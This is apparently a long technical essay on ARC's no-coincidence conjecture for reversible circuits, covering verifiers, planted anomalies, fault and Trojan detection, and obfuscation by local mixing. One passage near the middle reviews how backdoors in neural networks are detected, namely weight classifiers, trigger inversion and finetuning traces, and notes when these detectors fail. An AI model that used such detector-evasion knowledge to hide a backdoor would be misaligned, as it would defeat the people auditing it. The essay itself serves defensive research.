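This calculation is itself a heuristic argument. Even a proof of the Gowers conjecture would not justify it, because that conjecture covers only polynomial-time tests, and finding an input that violates P takes about 2^n runs of a typical circuit. We can prove a much weaker bound for long circuits whose gates act on random triples of wires. By the mixing theorem of Chen and colleagues, the outputs of such a circuit for any two inputs are almost independent. The number of violating inputs then has an average of about 2^n and a standard deviation of about 2^(n/2), so the probability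 that there are none is at most about 2^−n.

### Why rarity is not enough

A rare property can still turn up by accident if there are enough circuits. In ARC's ensemble, each of the n² layers can divide the wires into groups of three in (3n)!/(6^n·n!) ways, and each of the n groups gets one of 40,320 gates. The number of circuits is therefore

[(3n)! · 40,320^n / (6^n · n!)]^(n²).

Multiplying this by e^(−2^n) gives the number of circuits that we should expect to satisfy P by chance.

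| n | Wires | Gates | Possible circuits | Chance of P for each | Expected number by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 1,000 | 10^6,414 | 10^−445 | 10^5,969 |
| 15 | 45 | 3,375 | 10^22,809 | 10^−14,231 | 10^8,578 |
| 16 | 48 | 4,096 | 10^27,907 | 10^−28,462 | 10^−555 |
| 17 | 51 | 4,913 | 10^33,728 | 10^−56,924 | 10^−23,196 |

At n = 15, no one will ever draw a circuit that satisfies P by chance, but an enormous number of such circuits should exist, and there is no reason to expect an explanation for each of them. At n = 16, the expected number of such circuits drops far below one, and all larger sizes together add almost nothing to it. So if a circuit in this ensemble with 48 or more wires satisfies P, it would be outrageous for this to be an accident. Comparing the improbability of P with the number of candidate circuits replaces Gowers's requirement that a statement be natural.

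The conjecture also covers circuits with many more layers, and if they are long enough, accidents become likely again. But this requires about 2^n/(2 ln n + 10) gates, which is roughly 4,200 for n = 16 and grows almost as fast as 2^n. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of gates can then try all 2^(2n) relevant inputs.

Many circuits satisfy P for a reason. The simplest consists of 3n NOT gates, one on each wire. In a larger family, every gate on the last wire either preserves or flips that wire's bit, regardless of the other two bits. Of the 40,320 possible gates, 1,152 do this, or one in 35. The last wire passes through n² gates, and in half of these circuits the number of flips is odd, so the last bit is always flipped and P holds. At least ½·35^(−n²) of all circuits therefore satisfy P. For n = 16 this is about 10^−396, which exceeds the probability that P holds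 by accident by a factor with about 28,000 digits.

### The verifier and its advice

ARC's "computational no-coincidence conjecture" states that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, that reads a circuit together with a string of advice and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit that satisfies P, there is some advice, of length polynomial in the circuit's size, that makes V accept.
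- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

ARC suspects that the advice never needs to be much longer than the description of the circuit.

For the circuits that keep the last bit separate, the advice could just name the wire. V would follow it through its n² gates and check that the number of flips is odd. A random circuit passes this check with probability about 35^(−n²), so a verifier that made only this check would easily meet the second condition. It would fail the first, because circuits can satisfy P for many other reasons. A successful V needs a formal language that can express all of these reasons.

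V can accept a circuit that violates P. ARC considers a circuit that leaves the first n wires alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible structure. Only the middle n bits affect whether an input violates P, so there are 2^n relevant inputs, each with a probability of 2^−n of violating it. About 1/e, or 37%, of such circuits therefore satisfy P. V must accept those, and if it cannot distinguish them from the other 63%, it must accept all of them. The advice identifies the untouched wires, which makes P unsurprising but does not establish whether it holds.

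ARC is interested in the conjecture because of its work on neural networks. A trained network makes far smaller errors on its training data than a random network would, and ARC hopes to find the structure that explains this. If the conjecture turned out to be false for a substantial reason, ARC might lose faith that such explanations exist and change its research direction.

### Versions that did not work

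ARC's first version of the conjecture was about ordinary circuits that always output 1, but random circuits tended to be constant anyway. Suppose each gate in a wide layered circuit reads two random wires from the previous layer and computes a random function of them. Suppose we run the circuit on two inputs, and the runs differ on a fraction δ of the wires in some layer. A gate in the next layer reads at least one differing wire with probability 2δ − δ², and its outputs in the two runs then differ half the time. The new fraction is δ − δ²/2 on average, which is smaller than δ. It falls to about 0.2% after 1,000 layers, or two wires in a circuit 1,000 wires wide. Once no wires in a layer differ, the two runs are identical in every later layer.

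ARC next considered circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and the property that the output is never all zeros. This fixed another fault of the first version, in which a verifier could do well without advice by trying a few inputs. In the new version, a circuit may output all zeros so rarely that sampling would never find a case. But random circuits of this type still tend to become constant, so ARC turned to reversible circuits.

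The idea behind the conjecture was tested on triangles in random graphs before it was applied to circuits. Suppose there are three groups of n vertices, and each pair of vertices from different groups is joined with probability 1/√n. Ignoring constant factors, the graph has n^1.5 triangles on average, with a standard deviation of n^0.75. A graph with more than n^(1.75+ε) triangles, for some fixed ε > 0, is therefore about n^(1+ε) standard deviations above the average. If the number of triangles followed a normal distribution, the probability of this would be so small that none of the 2^(3n²) possible graphs should have that many triangles by accident.

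In this setting the no-coincidence statement is true, with a verifier that runs in time proportional to the number of edges. A verifier allowed any polynomial time could just count the triangles. One proof records the edges between each pair of groups in an n × n table of 0s and 1s. The number of triangles is the trace of the product of the three tables. The proof then subtracts the expected density, 1/√n, from every entry. The graph can have so many triangles only if one of the adjusted tables stretches some vector by a factor well above n^0.25, which almost never happens in a random graph. The advice is a pair of vectors that reveals the stretching, and the verifier checks it by going through the edges once.

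The same kind of result holds for longer cycles and for permanents, which are like determinants without the minus signs and are much harder to compute. These settings were too simple to be informative. For triangles, the explanation is always roughly that some sets of vertices have too many edges between them, but circuits can satisfy P for reasons that have little in common.

### Why the verifier may make mistakes

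P is easy to disprove, since one can point to an input that violates it. Proving that P holds is harder. ARC shows that deciding whether P holds is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose "no" answers have short proofs. Let D be an ordinary circuit with n input bits and one output bit. The construction is a reversible circuit on three blocks of n wires, x, y and z. If D(x) = 1, the reversible circuit changes nothing, and if D(x) = 0, it flips every bit of z.

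If z starts as all zeros, it ends as all zeros exactly when D(x) = 1. So the new circuit satisfies P exactly when D never outputs 1. ARC's footnote states this condition backwards. Deciding whether a circuit can ever output 1 is a standard NP-complete problem, and no one knows a general way to give a short proof that a circuit never outputs 1.

If V had to reject every circuit that violates P, its advice would be a short proof of P, and so also a short proof that D never outputs 1. Every problem in coNP would then have short proofs for its "yes" answers, so NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP equals coNP, a verifier that makes no mistakes exists. Most complexity theorists, and the researchers behind the conjecture, believe that the two classes are different.

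V can avoid this difficulty because it only has to reject 99% of random circuits. The circuit built from D looks nothing like a random one, since two thirds of its wires always end with the values they started with, and the rest either all flip or all stay the same. V can accept the circuit for that reason, without any information about D.

The conjecture would be very hard to refute. It would be true if NP equalled coNP, so a refutation would prove that the two classes differ and therefore that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. ARC expects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved or refuted from ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out that some large circuit has the property in the conjecture purely by accident. ARC still thinks someone could realistically find a specific verifier that probably works.

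### Is 99% the right figure?

The figure is fairly arbitrary, and the researchers behind the conjecture suspect that V could reject all but an exponentially small fraction of random circuits. There is also an argument that, under an additional assumption, a verifier with a 1% error rate can be made more accurate.

V's mistakes are the circuits that it accepts even though they violate P. Deciding whether a circuit is a mistake is an NP problem, since the advice and a violating input together prove that it is one. Deciding whether a circuit violates P is NP-complete. So there is an efficient translation f that turns any circuit C into a circuit f(C) that violates P exactly when C is a mistake. If C satisfies P, it is not a mistake, so f(C) also satisfies P and V accepts both circuits with suitable advice. We can therefore define a stricter verifier that accepts C only when given advice that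 makes V accept both C and f(C). It still accepts every circuit that satisfies P, and it rejects every mistake C for which V rejects f(C).

If each round of this procedure corrected half the remaining mistakes, 14 rounds would reduce the error from 1% to less than one in a million. But if each translation squares the size of the circuit, 14 rounds raise that size to the power 16,384, which is polynomial but useless in practice.

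The additional assumption is that one can always find a translation that corrects some fixed share of the mistakes. This is doubtful if V is lenient. A translated circuit will probably look artificial, like the one built from D. A verifier that accepts anything artificial will accept all translated circuits, so the extra check will correct nothing. To avoid this, f would have to produce circuits that look random to V.

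V's running time must also grow faster than log(1/ε), where ε is the share of mistakes. Otherwise, we could make ε smaller than one divided by the number of circuits, and V would make no mistakes, which would again imply NP = coNP.

The choice of ensemble can matter more than the percentage. A Toffoli gate leaves 000 unchanged, so a circuit made only of Toffoli gates maps the all-zeros string to itself and violates P. If the random circuits contained only Toffoli gates, V could accept every circuit that has any other kind of gate without using the advice, and the conjecture would be trivially true. ARC's ensemble avoids this because only one in eight of its gates leaves 000 unchanged.

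### Facts that have no short explanation

A more basic objection is that many mathematical facts have no short explanation. Kurt Gödel showed that some provable statements have only extremely long proofs in a given formal system. Stephen Wolfram has argued that many simple programs are "computationally irreducible", meaning that the only way to find out what they do is to run them. On this view, some circuits might satisfy P for no deeper reason.

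However, most facts of this kind are not surprising. An arbitrary program that stops after exactly 100 steps needs no explanation, since it had to stop at some point or run forever. If programs in some family are specified by ten bits, and each has a 1% chance of behaving in a certain way, we should expect about ten of the 1,024 programs to do so for no particular reason. The no-coincidence principle applies only when a property is too improbable for us to expect even one of the candidates to have it by chance, as is true of P for n ≥ 16.

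The objection about long proofs is also weaker than it seems, because V doesn't need a proof. If NP and coNP are different, some circuits D never output 1 but have no short proof of this. The reversible circuits built from them satisfy P, and V can accept them because of their obvious structure.

But V is a fixed algorithm with a fixed language for describing reasons, and some reasons may be impossible to express in it. The conjecture can then hold only if every circuit with such a reason also has some cruder structure that V can recognise. The circuits built from D do have such structure, but deliberately obfuscated circuits may not, which makes them a more serious threat to the conjecture.

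### Typical circuits and all circuits

We should expect a circuit drawn at random from those that satisfy P to have a simple explanation. In ARC's ensemble, already at n = 8, the circuits that keep the last bit separate outnumber those expected to satisfy P by chance, and they are only one family among many. When ARC's researchers experimented with small circuits, they found that those satisfying P had very obvious structure, visible just from looking at the gates.

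This evidence concerns typical circuits, but the first condition of the conjecture applies to every circuit that satisfies P. A random draw almost always produces one of the most common structures, so we learn little from it about the rare ones. Yet a single family of unexplained circuits could refute the conjecture. Gowers suggests that greater coincidences are easier to explain, but only on average.

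### Do logic and statistics belong together?

One could accept all this and still doubt that there is a single theory of heuristic arguments. Number theorists prove some facts and estimate others by treating primes as random, but the two methods may work well together without a common formal language. If so, searching for one could be a mistake.

Circuits provide a better argument for a common language than number theory does, because explaining a single circuit may require both methods. For example, a circuit might have two parts. One searches a finite range for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and outputs 0 if there is none. The other scrambles its input into 100 output bits that look random. To estimate how often the whole circuit outputs only zeros, we need a theorem for the first part, which always outputs 0, and a statistical model for the second, which outputs all zeros with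 probability about 2^−100. Under the presumption of independence, we multiply the two probabilities.

Even if a common language exists, the explanations may be impossible to find. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it, and a circuit that uses this encryption may behave surprisingly for a reason that only someone with the secret key can see. The conjecture can still hold, since the advice can include the key. But the conjecture requires only that suitable advice exists, so a proof would not provide a way to find that advice.

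## Easy cases: anomalies that an efficient method can find

For many anomalies, an efficient method can find the relevant structure without advice. We can test a method by planting an anomaly in some circuits and mixing them with ordinary random ones. *The replica symmetric phase of random constraint satisfaction problems* (2018) calls telling the two groups apart the detection problem, and describes it as the most modest question one can ask about planted instances. Whether a case is easy depends on how the anomaly arose and on whether the method can read the gates or only run the circuit.

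### An altered or missing gate

Suppose an engineer has the gate list of a circuit and a device that should compute the same function, but one gate in the device is wrong. Ordinary circuits can mask such an error. For example, a chain of AND gates can compute whether all eight input bits are 1. If an error flips the AND of the first two bits, the final output changes only when the other six bits are all 1, which happens for 4 of the 256 possible inputs.

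*Characteristics of reversible circuits for error detection* (Burgholzer, Wille and Kueng, 2022) proves that reversible circuits never mask a single reversible error. The correct circuit is a part R₁ followed by a part R₂, and the faulty one has an extra permutation E between them. If a gate is missing, E is that gate's inverse. R₁ turns a uniformly random input into a uniformly random string, and R₂ never sends two different strings to the same output. The faulty circuit therefore gives a wrong output exactly when E changes the string that reaches it, whatever the rest of the circuit does.

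If E acts on k bits, it permutes 2^k strings, and any permutation that does something moves at least two of them. A random input therefore reveals the error with probability at least

2/2^k = 2^−(k−1),

and ln(1/δ)·2^(k−1) random inputs are enough to find it with probability 1 − δ. A stray NOT gate (k = 1) shows up on every input. A missing Toffoli gate shows up on a quarter of inputs, so 17 random inputs reveal it 99% of the time, whether the circuit has ten gates or a million. If a uniformly random three-bit gate has taken the place of the right one, an average of 7/8 of all inputs give a wrong output.

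Two errors can still mask each other. In an example from Burgholzer and colleagues, the errors are two stray NOT gates on the same control wire, one before and one after a large gate that flips one wire when all the others are 1. Together they change only 4 of the 2^n outputs. Such masking seems to be rare in practice. In simulations on random circuits with 20 wires and 4,000 gates, a small number l of errors took about 2^(k−1)/l inputs to find, as if the errors were independent.

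A wire that is stuck at 0 or 1 is a different type of fault because it destroys information. *Fault Testing for Reversible Circuits*, by Patel, Hayes and Markov, showed that for any given stuck wire, half of all inputs expose the fault. For a circuit with 64 wires and a million three-bit gates, some set of at most 23 inputs exposes every possible stuck wire, although the proof gives no practical way to find the set. The same inputs expose any combination of stuck wires, because the circuit after the last fault works correctly and carries the wrong value to the output.

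A wrong output shows that the device is faulty but not where the fault is. To locate it, the engineer can run the correct circuit forwards from the input and backwards from the device's output. At the faulty gate, the two runs differ on at most the three wires that the gate touches, while far from it they differ on about half of all wires. A few wrong outputs are usually enough to identify the gate and the mistakes in its table, which completely explains the fault.

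All this depends on having a correct circuit for comparison. If someone replaces one gate of a random circuit with another random gate, the result is another random circuit from the same ensemble, so the change can't be detected without the original.

### Errors too rare for sampling

If an anomaly affects a fraction p of inputs, testing about 4.6/p random inputs will find it with 99% probability. At a million runs per second, finding the rarest possible error this way takes five seconds on 21 bits, 59 days on 41 bits, and about 168,000 years on 61 bits.

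The gate list can make up for this. *On the Difficulty of Inserting Trojans in Reversible Computing Architectures* (Cui, Saeed and colleagues, 2017) considers a malicious manufacturer who secretly adds a gate to a chip. The gate flips one wire when all its control wires are 1, and if it has n − 1 controls, only two of the 2^n inputs trigger it. The tester has the intended gate list but cannot see inside the chip. For each place where the extra gate could be, the tester sets every wire there to 1 and runs the intended circuit backwards from there to find the input that produces those values.

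A circuit of m gates has m + 1 such places, so m + 1 inputs are enough. A circuit with 128 wires and 16,384 gates needs 16,385 inputs, while random testing would take around 2^127. The input that gives a wrong output shows where the extra gate is, and running the circuit backwards from that output to the same place shows which wire the gate flips.

The test needs so few inputs because the tester knows what form the anomaly takes. For up to four extra gates, about 2.1 million inputs are enough. They are chosen so that each wire in turn is 0 at each place in the circuit while the others are 1. With more than four extra gates, an attacker can surround the trigger with gates that cancel each other but keep these test patterns from reaching it. If the extra gate could respond to any chosen combination of 0s and 1s on its controls, the tester would have 2^127 combinations to try at each place.

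### Separate blocks and skewed gate counts

To plant separate blocks, one can divide 128 wires at random into two halves and allow only gates whose three wires lie in the same half. Someone with the gate list can find the halves in one pass by linking wires that share a gate. Someone with only query access can flip one input bit and note which output bits change. Each output bit in the same half changes with probability about 1/2, while those in the other half never change. After flipping the same bit in 20 different starting strings, the chance of missing any of the 64 wires in its half is about 1 in 16,000. A wire that no gate touches is a block of its own and is even easier to find, since its output always equals its input.

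The list of blocks shows that no gate connects the two halves, which explains why a change in one never affects the other. But reading the gates and running the circuit can give different answers. If a gate connects the halves and its inverse immediately follows, the two cancel, so the gate list seems to show one block while the queries still show two.

Skewed gate counts have the opposite problem. Suppose the planted circuits have twice the usual share of affine gates, one in 15 instead of one in 30. Among 16,384 gates, the expected number rises from 546 to 1,092. The standard deviation for ordinary circuits is about 23, so counting the affine gates is enough to identify the planted ones. But their outputs probably look just as random as those of ordinary circuits, so the count shows how someone chose the gates without explaining what the circuit does.

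Jacob Hilton of ARC notes that the verifier in the no-coincidence conjecture could start with such a count and treat any circuit with unusual proportions as possibly structured. The conjecture allows this, but relying on it would do little to explain why P holds.

### A conserved quantity, from planting to explanation

A circuit conserves a quantity if the quantity always has the same value for the output as for the input. Of the 40,320 three-bit gates, 36 never change the number of 1s. In total, 576 gates, including these 36, preserve parity, meaning whether the number of 1s is odd or even, and another 576 always reverse it. Aaronson and colleagues proved that if the gates can act on any wires, the only conserved quantities, apart from some complications with affine gates, are the number of 1s, its remainder after division by a fixed number, and the parity of the number of positions where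 two inputs both have a 1.

One query can detect a conserved number of 1s, because the all-zeros string must then map to itself. That query also shows that the circuit violates P. Detecting conserved parity takes more queries because a random permutation preserves parity on half of all inputs, but 40 random inputs reduce the chance of a false alarm to about one in a trillion.

It is harder if the circuit conserves the parity of only some of its wires, and the method doesn't know which. Here is a small case with four wires, a, b, c and d. The planter secretly chooses the set {a, c, d} and then four gates that preserve its parity:

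1. Flip b unless c and d are both 1.
2. Flip both a and c when b is 1.
3. Swap c and d when a is 1.
4. Flip b when a and d are both 1.

Someone who has not seen the gates makes five queries and XORs each output with its input to see which bits changed.

| Input abcd | Output | Changed bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 1001 | 1001 |
| 1000 | 0110 | 1110 |
| 0100 | 0000 | 0100 |
| 0010 | 1100 | 1110 |
| 0001 | 1011 | 1010 |

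If the circuit conserves the parity of some set of wires, an even number of the wires in that set must change each time. The third row changes only b, so b is not in the set. The first row changes a and d, so the set contains both or neither. The last row gives the same condition for a and c. The only set left is {a, c, d}. A method that checked only the parity of all four wires would have missed this set, because in the third row the circuit turns a string with one 1 into a string with none.

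On four wires, five queries are weak evidence, because each of the 15 possible sets has about one chance in 32 of passing by luck. Checking each gate confirms the anomaly that the queries detected and explains it. Gates 1 and 4 change only b, which is outside the set {a, c, d}. Gate 2 flips two wires in the set, and gate 3 swaps two. None of these gates can change the set's parity, so the circuit conserves it on all 16 inputs.

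The same method works on 128 wires, where there are about 3 × 10^38 possible sets. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds the right set from about 170 queries, with less than one chance in a trillion that any wrong set fits them all. The gate check is just as fast, since each gate has only eight possible inputs. But the check can fail even when the circuit conserves the parity, because one gate may change the parity and a later gate may restore it. Then the method still finds the set, but the explanation has to cover several gates at once.

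### Obvious reasons for property P

A circuit on 3n wires has property P if no input ending in n zeros has an output ending in n zeros. The simplest such circuit negates every bit. One query is enough to make the negation obvious, and the NOT gates explain why P holds.

Testing P by running the circuit is practical only for small circuits. For n = 10, an ordinary random circuit violates P on about one in 1,024 of the inputs that end in ten zeros. If 5,000 such inputs produce no violation, the circuit is almost certainly unusual. For n = 40, violations occur on only about one in a trillion inputs, so finding none in 5,000 is almost no evidence that the circuit is unusual.

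Linear algebra can sometimes find a reason for P to hold even when violations would be too rare to find by sampling. Suppose some subset of the last n output bits has odd parity for every input ending in n zeros. Then those bits can never all be 0, so P holds. For n = 40, Gaussian elimination finds such a subset, if one exists, from about 80 queries. This method works for the circuit that negates every bit, circuits that always flip the last bit, and many others.

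P can also hold for a reason that this test misses. Let u and v be two of the first 2n wires, and y and z two of the last n. One gate flips y unless u and v are both 0, and another flips z unless u and v are both 1. If y and z start at 0, at least one of them ends at 1, so P holds as long as no other gate acts on y or z. But neither y, z nor their XOR is constant. A broader linear test, which allows any input and output bits, would find that the XOR of the outputs of y and z is the opposite of u ⊕ v. This relation correctly marks the circuit as unusual, but it doesn't explain P.

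To find the reason, a method could look for pairs of the last n output bits that are never both 0. For n = 40 there are 780 pairs, and 100 queries on inputs ending in zeros are enough to rule out the pairs that are sometimes both 0. But the reason may involve more bits, and there are about 850 million groups of ten. Increasing the number of bits involved is therefore one way to make the case gradually harder.

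Queries alone can only show that two bits are rarely both 0, but the two gates are enough to prove that they never are. ARC accepts that a clever verifier based on sampling might make its conjecture trivial, and says it would then want to revise the conjecture.

### Clues left by the planting procedure

The hidden parity has a weakness as a test case, because individual gates can reveal that a circuit was planted. Suppose the secret set contains 64 of the 128 wires. About 88% of random gates touch the set, and the planter must choose each of these gates to preserve the parity of some of the gate's own wires. At most 10% of uniformly random gates have this property. A method could therefore identify the planted circuits by checking a few dozen gates, without knowing which wires are in the set or that the whole circuit conserves anything.

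The same problem arises in k-SAT, where the task is to find true-or-false values for many variables that satisfy a list of clauses. Each clause names k variables and a desired value for each, and is satisfied if at least one of them has its desired value. The obvious way to plant a solution is to choose it first and keep only random clauses that it satisfies. *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* (Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) explains that a majority vote over the values the clauses name for each variable then reveals the solution.

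For k = 3, there are eight patterns of agreement and disagreement between a clause and the solution, and the planter excludes only the one with three disagreements. In the other seven, 12 of the 21 desired values (57%) agree with the solution. If a variable appears in 1,000 clauses, the majority of its desired values is wrong about three times in a million.

"Quiet" planting avoids such clues. *Reweighted belief propagation and quiet planting for random K-SAT* (2012) defines planting as quiet when planted and random instances have the same typical properties. One approach is to choose the clauses so that their literals agree and disagree with the planted solution equally often. *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (2013) notes that XOR constraints can hide a solution even better, but that Gaussian elimination then finds it, as it finds the hidden parity.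 Ahmadi and colleagues say that a little noise can prevent this. They also point out that one instance cannot show that a problem is hard, because someone can build that instance's details into an algorithm. For the same reason, success on one planted circuit does not show that a method works on others.

A method that detects backdoors in neural networks can fail when the planting procedure changes. A backdoor, or Trojan, makes a network misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier on the weights of clean and backdoored networks, without running any of them. The classifier's score is the probability that it ranks a random backdoored network above a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. The standard version scored between 0.89 and 1.00 in five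 rounds of a US government competition, but only 0.52 in a sixth, where the test networks had different triggers and came from a different distribution.

The only entry to score above 0.8 in that round used a form of trigger inversion, which works backwards to reconstruct the trigger. This is closer to an explanation, since the trigger causes the misbehaviour. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on the programme behind the competition, describes trigger inversion as arguably the programme's most successful approach, though it takes a lot of computation. However, weight classifiers do not always fail on new triggers. Huster and colleagues trained their detector on small image classifiers with one trigger and tested it on classifiers with another. It scored between 0.83 and 1.00 after they sorted the weights to remove differences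 in their order.

Planted behaviour can also leave traces in a network's internal activity. Researchers often create test models by finetuning, or training an existing model further on a narrow set of examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' internal activity before and after finetuning, as they read the first few words of unrelated text. The differences alone often revealed the subject of the finetuning, such as baking. Mixing ordinary text into the training examples mostly removed the traces, which suggests they came from how researchers had made the models.

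In circuits, one can control for such clues with decoys. Some circuits satisfy P because they flip a separate last bit an odd number of times. Their decoys come from the same procedure, but with an even number of flips. The last bit then always keeps its value, which makes violations of P twice as common as in an ordinary random circuit. A method that only recognises unusual gates on the last wire cannot tell the two groups apart and will be right half the time. To do better, it has to determine whether the flips cancel, which is the reason P holds or fails.

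## Hard cases: structure hidden by rewriting the circuit

Any reversible circuit followed by its own inverse returns every input unchanged, because the two middle gates cancel, then the two on either side of them, and so on to the ends. This is easy to see by reading the gates from the middle outwards. Replacing small groups of gates with different groups that compute the same thing makes it harder to see. The replacements preserve the circuit's function but remove the cancelling pairs, and the number of replacements sets the difficulty.

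Take four wires, a, b, c and d, and write "flip b if a" for a gate that flips b when a is 1. The original circuit has three gates followed by the same three in reverse order. Three replacements disguise it:

- "Flip b if a, flip c if b" becomes "flip c if b, flip c if a, flip b if a".
- "Flip d if a and c, flip c if b" becomes "flip c if b, flip d if a and c, flip d if a and b".
- "Flip d if a and b, flip b if a" becomes "flip b if a, flip d if a and not b".

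Two neighbouring gates that don't affect each other also change places. The last column follows the input 1010 through the rewritten circuit.

| Gate | Original circuit | Rewritten circuit | abcd after this gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flip b if a | flip c if b | 1010 |
| 2 | flip c if b | flip c if a | 1000 |
| 3 | flip d if a and c | flip d if a and c | 1000 |
| 4 | flip d if a and c | flip b if a | 1100 |
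| 5 | flip c if b | flip c if b | 1110 |
| 6 | flip b if a | flip d if a and c | 1111 |
| 7 | | flip b if a | 1011 |
| 8 | | flip d if a and not b | 1010 |

The rewritten circuit still returns all 16 inputs unchanged. Three of its gates occur twice, but no reordering brings two equal gates together, because a gate that interferes with both always stands between them. A program that only looks for cancelling pairs therefore cannot simplify the circuit.

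A program that looks for shorter versions of three gates at a time can remove the whole circuit. Gates 3 and 4 don't affect each other, so the program can swap them to bring gates 1, 2 and 4 together, then replace those three with two gates that do the same thing. Four more steps of this kind remove the remaining gates. To stop such a program, the rewriting has to spread the structure over groups of gates too large to search.

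Rewriting hides why a circuit does nothing, but the behaviour is still easy to detect. On 100 wires, one random query makes it almost certain that the circuit is unusual, since a random permutation would return the input unchanged with probability 2^−100. Adding decoys makes detection hard as well. A decoy is a circuit followed by its inverse, with gates inserted between them that flip one wire only when all but one of the others are 1. Each decoy changes exactly four inputs, whatever surrounds the inserted gates. After the same amount of rewriting, nobody could tell the decoys from the circuits that do nothing by running them on random inputs.

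### Worst cases and typical cases

Two reversible circuits compute the same permutation exactly when running the first, then the inverse of the second, leaves every input unchanged. Checking whether two circuits are equivalent is therefore the same problem as checking whether a single circuit does nothing. Jordan (2013), in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete*, proved that this problem is among the hardest of those whose "no" answers have short proofs, in this case an input on which the circuits differ. The result covers circuits of Toffoli gates and counts two circuits as equivalent only if they agree on every setting of all the wires, including spare ones.

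If NP and coNP are different, some circuits that do nothing have no short proof that they do nothing. But a circuit made by a moderate number of replacements always has a short proof, which is the list of replacements, each checkable with a small truth table. The theorem therefore doesn't show that rewritten circuits are hard. They may be easy, like the one on four wires, or hard for a reason other than a lack of short proofs.

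Canetti, Chamon and colleagues point out in *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing* that if a polynomial number of small replacements could always turn one circuit into any other of the same size and function, the list of steps would be a short proof of equivalence, and NP would equal coNP. So some pairs of equivalent circuits probably have no short sequence of replacements connecting them.

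### Obfuscation by local mixing

An ideal obfuscator would turn a program into a black box that reveals nothing except its outputs. This is impossible in general, because the text of some programs reveals more than any number of runs could. Cryptographers aim instead for indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the obfuscated versions of any two circuits with the same size and function.

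This means that an obfuscated circuit hides whatever any equivalent circuit of the same size would hide. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation* (Gheorghiu, Gupte and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a circuit whose gates reveal a secret string. If another circuit computes the same function without revealing the string, the obfuscated version of the first circuit cannot reveal it either.

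Jain, Lin and Sahai found the first construction proven secure under fairly well-understood assumptions, but it makes programs impractically large and slow. Canetti and his co-authors want to get the same result by rewriting reversible circuits a few gates at a time. Their method would add no wires and multiply the number of gates by a factor polynomial in the number of wires and the desired level of security.

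The construction starts from a much weaker obfuscator that only has to work on random circuits of limited length, against an observer who never sees the original. Two obfuscated versions of the same random circuit must not look more alike than two long circuits drawn at random from all those that compute the same function. The obfuscated circuit must also reveal nothing to someone who can run each half of the original separately.

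They also need an assumption about circuits with a known function. Any circuit can be cut into two parts, A and B, and disguised in two ways. The first is to draw a long circuit at random from all those that compute A followed by B. The second is to choose a random circuit R, draw a long random circuit for A followed by R, and attach a long random circuit for the inverse of R followed by B. The assumption is that no efficient observer can tell the two results apart, even by reading every gate. It builds on the Gowers conjecture, which covers only observers who run the circuit. It may be impossible to refute by experiment even if false, because nobody knows how to draw these circuits efficiently.

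Given the weak obfuscator and this assumption, Canetti and colleagues can obfuscate every reversible circuit in three steps:

1. Take a random circuit, obfuscate it twice independently, and attach the second version in reverse to the first. The result is a circuit that does nothing and has no visible seam.
2. To hide a single gate, draw such circuits until one begins with that gate, then delete the gate. What remains must undo the deleted gate, and since each gate is its own inverse, it computes the gate itself. With some relabelling of wires, this takes at most 16 draws on average.
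3. Join the hidden gates one after another, and obfuscate the stretch around each join again.

The output is indistinguishable from a processed version of a long random circuit with the same function, which is a stronger guarantee than indistinguishability obfuscation. The construction still needs a weak obfuscator. The paper proposes a candidate but gives only informal arguments that it is secure.

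### Inflating and kneading

In a random circuit, most pairs of gates don't affect each other. If the candidate replaced only short runs of consecutive gates, it would mostly change their order, and an attacker could undo that by sorting. The candidate therefore picks groups of gates that interact, even if other gates are between them.

In the first stage, it replaces very small groups of gates with somewhat larger ones, for example two gates with ten. Each replacement leaves a clump of gates that has a shorter equivalent. The designers describe how an attacker can exploit this by finding such clumps, shrinking them and repeating, much as in the four-wire example. The second stage is meant to prevent this by replacing larger groups with others of the same size, so that the circuit stops growing and the redundancy spreads over ever larger regions.

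The obfuscator must find replacements in polynomial time, which restricts it to groups whose size grows no faster than log log n. An attacker can search groups of that size too. Security therefore depends on the unproved claim that many small replacements produce redundancy that no small search can find.

Killari (2025) describes how an early implementation failed in *Breaking the $10,000 iO Bounty*. In November 2024, the Ethereum Foundation and two other groups published a 64-wire circuit that they had obfuscated by local mixing, which increased it from 1,024 gates to more than 200,000. They offered $10,000 for any equivalent circuit with at most 1,024 gates.

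Killari built a table of all circuits with up to three gates on up to four wires, then searched the published circuit for short stretches that had a smaller equivalent in the table. Replacing them removed more than half the gates. Randomly swapping the order of gates that don't affect each other exposed more of them. For stretches with five to eight wires, Killari's program tested whether one wire could replace another, which often made the stretch small enough for the table. The circuit shrank to 1,023 gates and later to fewer than 800. The short circuit and the published one gave the same outputs on the random inputs tested, although that doesn't prove them equivalent.

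The organisers said that a bug had made their circuit easier to attack, and the circuit was much smaller than the design calls for, so the attack is weak evidence against the method. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the proposal uses n^4 gates and n^5 kneading steps for n wires, or about 17 million gates and a billion steps for 64 wires. But the attack does show that a table of three-gate circuits and some time can be enough to undo insufficient rewriting.

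### Circuits as a gas

Chamon and colleagues describe in the language of thermodynamics what complete rewriting would achieve. They fix the number of gates N and the permutation P, and define the circuit's entropy as the base-2 logarithm of the number of N-gate circuits that compute P. If the shortest circuit for P has K gates, the other N − K gates are free to form cancelling pairs. With G possible gates, the entropy is therefore at least

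½(N − K)·log₂ G.

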